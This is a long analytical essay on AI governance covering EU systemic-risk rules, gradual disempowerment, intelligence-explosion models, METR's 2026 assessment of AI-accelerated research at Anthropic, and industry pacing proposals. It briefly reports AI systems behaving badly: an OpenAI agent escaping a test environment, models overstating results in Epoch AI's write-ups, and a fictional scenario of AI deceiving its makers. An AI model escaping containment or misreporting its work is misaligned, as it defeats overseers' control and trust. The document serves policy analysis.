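The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly than finance does. In finance, it usually refers to a failure that spreads through a whole system, as when one bank's collapse brings down others. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

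The risk still has to come from what a leading model can do, although "society as a whole" sounds broad enough to include structural effects. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by attacking it (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

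President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also focused on individual models. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The main concern was models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. The order's sections on jobs and competition mostly called for studies and guidance from government agencies.

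Critics think the EU's definition excludes too much. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that a model can lose its classification when better models appear, even though its risks and uses have not changed. The paper also objects to the requirement of a market impact, since disinformation can damage democratic debate without showing up in market figures. It proposes that the law define systemic risk broadly and then set separate thresholds to determine which developers have duties.

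The fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more models each year. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most capable models. That limit would make the law easier to enforce but move it further from structural risk, which can also come from ordinary systems that millions of people use.

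The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach. The Commission says it can also designate such models itself, using criteria such as the number of users. But developers of designated models all have the same duties, so a model that is risky because so many people rely on it would get much the same tests as one that is risky because it can design a pathogen.

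### What a test before release could find

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model that can help engineers write software for tracking submarines. The same ability would also help biologists follow whales. Testers could measure how well the software picks out a submarine's sound from ocean noise, but they could not learn from the model how many submarines a rival has at sea, how well hidden its commanders believe those submarines are, or how frightened its leaders would be in a crisis. The tests would provide part of the information needed to estimate *f* in the calculation above, and none of what is needed to estimate *p*.

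The company would then have to decide what to do with the results. If ten companies offered similar models, each could truthfully report that withholding its own would barely reduce the danger, even if the ten together had made a war much more likely. Assessing models one at a time easily misses this kind of risk.

The AI Act might not apply to a specialised sonar program, because it excludes systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes, and such a program may need far less computing power than the threshold.

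The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, does commit developers that sign it to look beyond test results. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Markus Anderljung, who had led the work on "Frontier AI Regulation", was one of its vice-chairs. Signatories agree to gather "model-independent information", such as forecasts, market analyses and records of past incidents. They also agree to write scenarios for each risk, estimate how large it is, and keep monitoring the model after release.

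A conscientious developer could use this process to think about nuclear stability. But the code covers only risks "stemming from the model". The developer responds to an unacceptable risk with safety or security measures for that model, but cannot negotiate a limit on submarine tracking between two navies.

### Reasons to regulate models anyway

Under rules for models, regulators can measure something, such as training compute, and hold the developer responsible. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much AI has increased the temptation to strike first, and there is no single company to fine for it. It is also easier to supervise a small number of developers. The leaders of the drafting group wanted about 100 people in the EU's AI safety unit, which might be enough to supervise 15 companies but not everyone who uses AI.

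Calling a problem structural can also excuse people too easily. Uber's engineers, for example, were under pressure, but they still chose to switch off the brake. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

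Rules for AI models can reduce one kind of structural risk, the pressure on developers to neglect safety in a race, by improving their incentives. If a law had required every company to leave its emergency brakes on, Uber would not have looked worse than its competitors for doing so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point about regulation and legal liability, which change everyone's behaviour at once. Such pressure is harder to reduce between countries, which have no common authority. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed.

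Experts also favour measures aimed at models. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in subjects that included critical infrastructure and democracy as well as AI safety. Of the 27 measures they considered, three stood out, namely sharing reports of safety incidents, outside audits of models before release, and pre-release risk assessments. The survey recorded which measures the specialists expected to work and did not test whether they had worked in practice.

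However, the measurements are less reliable than they look. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Jackson and Raman (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found that regulators increasingly require systemic risk assessments, although rigorous quantitative methods for them do not exist. Their workshop with 22 experts left many questions open, including how to check whether a risk model is right.

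AI regulators arguably need not do everything. Diplomats can negotiate arms control, labour ministries can help people who lose their jobs, and competition authorities can deal with monopolies. This division of work is sensible if each problem stays within one field. Some researchers argued in 2025 that losses in one field make the others worse, in which case the division is much less reassuring.

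### Gradual disempowerment

In a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe extended the idea of structural risk to a danger from his 2018 agenda, the danger that competition would gradually erode what people value, including privacy and equality as well as safety.

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explained how people could also lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plan by AI systems to take over. They presented a version at a leading machine learning conference as *Position* (2025). The argument has five steps:

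1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but these systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and organisations that keep people in charge lose to those that do not.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to correct them.
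4. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. People can no longer steer events. In the worst case they cannot obtain what they need to live.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, this link would weaken even if people became much richer. Suppose total output grew from 100 to 2,000 while human spending tripled from 70 to 210. People's share of demand would fall from 70 to about 10 percent, and businesses would have less reason to pay attention to them. Kulveit and colleagues called this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy and push up the price of necessities.

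States have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their people and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police might be in a similar position.

The argument about culture is more speculative. The damage a harmful ideology did used to limit it, because a community that followed it too far would weaken and lose to others. If AI systems could spread an ideology by themselves, it would not depend on its human followers surviving.

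Fixing a problem in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This is a problem for the public wealth funds proposed in 2026, because a dividend can replace workers' wages but not the leverage they have from being able to strike.

### Objections to the argument

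The main criticism is that the argument shows some people losing power to others, not everyone losing it to machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages might disappear, but notes that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. As long as AI systems do what their owners want, an owner can let them make every business decision and still keep the profits. The owners would remain the main customers for culture, and political leaders would still hold office. The essay expresses doubt that a few dozen heads of government and company executives would all let themselves lose control when they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Its rough guess is that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

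Kulveit and colleagues thought owners would struggle to oversee systems that act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. They also cited England's landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people, so this example fits the critic's view at least as well. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, said in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that the danger would remain even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

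The critic has the better case about who would be left in control if AI systems reliably serve their owners. But it makes little difference to most people whether a machine or a billionaire makes the decisions, because someone with no wage, little property and no influence over the state is disempowered either way. The essay accepts that people could be disempowered like this without anyone deliberately seizing power, unlike in a coup.

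The essay also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a slow process gives people time to understand it and to get help from AI. This is reasonable for harms that people can reverse, but risky if the people who notice the harm have already lost the means to act, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues had in mind.

A different objection is that disempowerment might not be bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to the forum post that announced *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), also used the example of the aristocracy, whose decline few people now regret. But most people gained when aristocrats lost their privileges, so the comparison works only if AI systems have interests that matter morally, or if people do well despite losing their influence.

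Sociologists might doubt that people would give up without resisting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes matters worse but neglecting feedback that slows the decline, such as protest and political conflict. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would resist, but thought that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it would have to succeed in several competing countries to stop the process.

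### How far official documents cover structural effects

The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review backed by about 30 countries, groups risks in a way close to the 2019 division. The January 2025 edition sorted them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with job losses and dependence on a few companies in the last group. The February 2026 edition kept the three groups and put effects on the labour market and human autonomy in the third. "Systemic" here refers to the effects of AI's wide use in society, almost the reverse of its meaning in the AI Act. The report gives these effects official recognition but does not recommend policies.

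The EU's code covers structural risks only partly. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that developers must consider societal well-being and possible harm to democratic processes when they list a model's risks. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testers can look for signs of all four in a single model. Large-scale manipulation could weaken democracy, but a test of a model's persuasiveness does not measure how much a society relies on AI for its news.

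*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper that classifies AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many AI systems and has no single decisive event. In one version, capable AI comes into wide use, replaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. The paper concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after developers release their models, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

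### Policies that could address structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to international agreements, and one of their precedents was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. In the calculation above, shooting down a missile has the same effect as destroying it before launch, since both reduce the retaliation an attacker has to fear. The treaty therefore protected each side's ability to strike back, until the United States withdrew in 2002. A limit on tracking submarines would serve the same purpose, but it would be hard to verify because navies have many other reasons to listen to the ocean.

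The measures the US and China have discussed don't affect how easily one side can find the other's forces, but they would help in other ways. The channel for AI incidents could lower *p* if it let a leader explain a false alarm. Under their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, a machine could not launch them, though a frightened person could still decide to strike first.

Kulveit and colleagues suggested countering gradual disempowerment by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in the economy. They expected such limits to be mostly temporary, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that do not. They also proposed AI representatives that would argue for individual people's interests, and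 faster and more representative democratic procedures, but wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Measurement would be easier to start. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of the popular culture people consume comes from AI. Statistics offices could collect some of these figures without an international agreement or a test of any model. Regulators would then have something to measure besides the models, but would still have to decide whom to hold responsible when the figures got worse.

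## The intelligence explosion as a problem for governments

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Governments might have only months to notice it, whereas gradual disempowerment would probably take years.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. He argued that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

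By 2020 the idea of an intelligence explosion still mattered to researchers who worried that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but they disagreed about the evidence. Some argued from economic history that if growth had sped up along with the size of the world economy for thousands of years, the steady growth of the past century might be only a pause that AI could end. Garfinkel's "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" found little support for this claim. Most figures for premodern economies are close to guesswork, and a few separate jumps, such as the industrial revolution, fit them about as well as continuous acceleration does. This weakened one argument for an explosion, but whether AI can speed up its own development depends more on how AI research works than on past economic growth.

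The regulatory papers of 2023 made little use of the idea of an intelligence explosion. "Frontier AI Regulation" is mostly about what a particular model could do to the public. Testing a model's abilities does not show how much faster the developer will build the next model with its help. An explosion could also go on inside a company for months before the company released anything.

### The feedback condition

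Good was too confident. Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on a number, *r*, the doublings of software quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Here, doubling software quality means that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability. If AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed, the argument has four steps:

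1. To double software quality, researchers must multiply all the effort ever spent on it by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast in total.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

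| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 years |

When *r* is 2, the doublings take about 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. A regulator that needed three months to examine each new generation of AI could keep up with only the first three. The formula also implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as software approached the limits of the hardware, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

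### Estimates of *r* and the shortage of experiments

Researchers have estimated *r* from older kinds of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts it a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Estimates for computer vision are around 1.4, with wide margins of error. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the point at which AI takes over the research, with a middle value of 1.2. It gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. The range for *r* includes both a slow decline and a very fast explosion, so it gives governments good reason to prepare but does not indicate when an explosion might happen.

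The main objection is that research also requires experiments, which use computing power, and better software does not produce more chips. If research progress depends equally on labour and computing power, doubling the labour alone makes research only 1.41 times as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than 1, and most of the estimates are below 2.

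Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which partly answers the objection. But it helps less if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments as large as the latest models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They found that it could do so readily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in the other, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models.

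### "Situational Awareness" and the return of the idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) did most to bring the subject to a wider audience. It measured AI progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later defined the term more exactly in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a newer model if they had kept the older model's algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

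Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were increasing effective compute about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold in a decade. He thought that once AGI existed, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make that decade of progress in a year or less. He took the shortage of computing power for experiments seriously, but expected the copies to waste less of it than human researchers do, for instance by making fewer mistakes in their code.

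Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He therefore treated the intelligence explosion as a problem for governments, mainly the American one, which he wanted to stay ahead of China.

MacAskill and Moorhouse considered a wider set of problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025. They argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, while people would still make decisions at their usual speed. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours if it had happened ten times faster.

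They called the resulting problems grand challenges. These included AI systems escaping human control, new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power with the help of AI, a rush to claim resources in space, the treatment of digital minds, and the spread of AI-made persuasion. Bostrom and colleagues had written about several of these seven years earlier. The idea that they might all arrive within a few years of one another was new.

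MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that some of these problems cannot be left for superintelligent AI to solve when they arise, though they accepted that others can. A small group might seize power before AI advisers were good enough to help prevent it, and would then decide what the advisers worked on. Some opportunities also disappear early. For example, countries may agree to share the resources of space while nobody can reach them, but a country with the rockets and robots to take them has much less reason to agree. Dafoe gave the same reason for settling the division of wealth before anyone knew who would hold it. The argument for acting early is strong for agreements about power and property, but weaker for detailed rules on digital minds, since early rules could rest on wrong guesses about what such minds are like.

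### "AI 2027" and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional intelligence explosion month by month. An American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. By January 2027 its latest AI triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and by the end of that year the company has superintelligence. China steals one of the models along the way. After signs that the AI is deceiving its makers, a joint committee of officials and company leaders has to decide within weeks whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on and AI kills everyone. In the other they slow down and keep control, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

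The scenario was never a precise prediction, and Kokotajlo already expected somewhat later dates when it appeared. In November 2025 he said that events were moving more slowly than in the story and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. A year later, new evidence suggested that he might have revised his estimate in the wrong direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

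Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively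 guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's main estimate is that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores began to grow 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. The tasks have answers that a computer can grade, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to messier work.

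A doubling is not unusual in itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best scores on a similar public index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That earlier acceleration did not require AI to do the research. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

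Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double overall progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). Algorithms are only one source of progress. If better algorithms and more computing power had contributed equally, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. She used a range of two to three times. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experiments, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she guessed that the true figure was about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

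The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumptions, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Thomas Kwa, also of METR but writing for himself, pointed out that work other than coding can limit the benefit of faster coding. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else sped up, even instant coding could only double the output. A tenfold gain is possible only if the tasks AI cannot speed up originally took no more than a tenth of the time.

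Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, two to three times the old speed, is close to the pace OpenBrain reaches in January 2027 in the scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that reality was several months ahead of "AI 2027". Both writers said that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, or to AI that improves itself without people, in about a year. But one year of faster progress cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating. It could settle at twice the old speed, which would shorten the time available to governments without producing an explosion. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

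Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if one fears a race, but the redactions mean outsiders must trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz noted that the acceleration is much clearer when internal models are included. A government that studied only released models might therefore miss it. He supported a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

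### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a test for dangerous acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's safety policy defines a doubled pace as achieving in one year the progress that would have taken two without much help from AI. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The test applies whether Anthropic observes such a pace or only expects it.

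In August 2026 Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

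On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about one model.

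Relying on expectations is sensible when progress is accelerating, because the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company does not publish, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them.

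Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop when the threshold is met. It calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A self-imposed threshold gives governments a useful warning but does little to restrain a company with that plan.

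### Google DeepMind's figures and Epoch AI's test

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

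Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different account by the end of November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed by then, or he may have meant any help from AI rather than a measurable change in the trend. The October figures are stronger evidence because they come from a measurement, although Google measured itself and no outside evaluator had access like METR's at Anthropic.

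In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully solve the task.

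| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | Well-specified tasks and heavy redactions |
| Anthropic's statement | It has met its threshold for acceleration | It relies on unpublished forecasts |
| Google DeepMind's report | No significant speed-up | The company measured itself |
| Epoch AI's test | AI alone fell far short of a human method | It covers a single invention |

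These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch AI tested whether a model could make an important discovery alone, while METR measured how much AI speeds up people's work. METR likewise concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The feedback formula assumes that AI does all the research, so it does not yet describe any of these companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do disagree, and only more comparable measurements could show whether one company is ahead in automation or the two indexes differ.

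### Proposals to limit capability in steps

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed controlling the pace by having AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

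A rule of this kind addresses the regulator's problem in the example above, because the next step has to wait for the evidence even if AI could produce the next generation in six weeks. It also applies to models inside a company, as long as the limits cover training as well as release. However, the proposal works only if every leading company takes part. OpenAI said it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents got out of a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

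Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They thought society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but governments would need much better information to make that decision. METR saw much of the relevant data at one company only because the company invited it in.

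Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested it a week earlier as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. One clear advantage of perplexity over the compute thresholds of 2023 is that it should reflect improvements in algorithms, which those thresholds miss.

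Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable. Kaplan's objection is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but it doesn't rule out setting limits in steps. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do, although those tests would have to be updated as models improve.

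## Why these ideas lost ground, with the explanations compared

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued about how to limit the pace of AI progress, a subject that the regulatory papers of 2023 had mostly not covered. There are several rival explanations of why the field moved away from such subjects. Much of the evidence is what participants wrote about their own organisations, often years later.

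### Governments' demand for proposals

The simplest explanation is that governments began asking for help. In GovAI's report for 2023, Ben Garfinkel wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to the possibility that AI could transform the world. He thought governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and he wrote that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". A small research group that can supply such proposals has an obvious reason to put other work aside.

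GovAI's activities fit this account. It doubled its intake of short-term research fellows from 12 to 24 in 2023 and planned to host 37 in 2024, partly because it saw more job openings in AI governance than ever. Former fellows went to the UK's AI Safety Institute, think tanks and AI companies. Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had been preparing for such a moment for years, and did not describe any of this as a change of course. A director would want donors to see it that way, but his claim is consistent with Flynn's 2017 advice that people should be in position when governments suddenly needed them.

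Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, was less satisfied with the same period. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he wrote that organisations worried about frontier AI had worked hard to use the policy window that opened after ChatGPT's release, but that it now looked too small for their ambitions. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, had failed. The EU had passed its AI Act, but the law was very unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Biden's executive order was in danger and has since been withdrawn.

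Leicht partly blamed the timing. Rules against abilities AI does not yet have impose costs immediately and bring benefits later, if at all. To win support for them, advocates described vivid dangers such as AI-assisted pathogens, and they lost credibility when evidence suggested the current risk was limited. They also gained allies who made the subject more partisan, and opponents who now know one another and will organise faster next time. Leicht thought advocates might have done better to concentrate on government bodies like the AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance. He accepted that this advice is less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

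His account supports Garfinkel's main point that a political opening drew people towards regulation. But if advocates pushed for more than governments were willing to adopt, government demand cannot fully explain the shift. Part of it came from the field's own decision about how to use the opening.

### Reasons that predate ChatGPT

Some of the change began before ChatGPT and the AI summits. In 2021, when a reader of *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* asked about regulation, a member of the group gave three reasons for its growing interest in practical advice: the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some staff preferred more policy-relevant work. This is better evidence than most later recollections because those later events could not have influenced the answer.

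The older questions had also produced little usable guidance. The best evidence is the bottlenecks Muehlhauser described the same year. If experienced people cannot agree on which goals are good after years of discussion, some of them can reasonably try something else.

That explains why work on the most basic questions declined, but not what happened to the Windfall Clause. The clause had illustrative rates, a legal argument and replies to its critics, and the member of GovAI who replied in 2021 put it first in a list of the group's policy work. A company could have signed a version of it before anyone settled the nature of superintelligence. The timing also fits poorly, since GovAI's papers on the older themes became scarce only from 2024, three years after Muehlhauser's assessment.

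### Where the Windfall Clause researchers went

Another explanation is that people who had written about the long term took jobs with other duties. Six people wrote the 2020 report on the Windfall Clause, and their careers are a small test of this explanation.

Only Garfinkel is still on the centre's staff, as executive director, according to GovAI's *Team*. Allan Dafoe is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind.

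Cullen O'Keefe had already joined OpenAI before the report came out. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, an online question session from January 2020, he wrote that he had worked on its policy team since August and was thinking a lot about how AGI could benefit everyone. He appears to have resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*. He then joined the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where he is managing director of research. Several of the recent publications listed in LawAI's *Cullen O’Keefe* are about how governments use AI and whether that use respects the rule of law.

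Jade Leung helped found GovAI and later became governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She worked there from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. She later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

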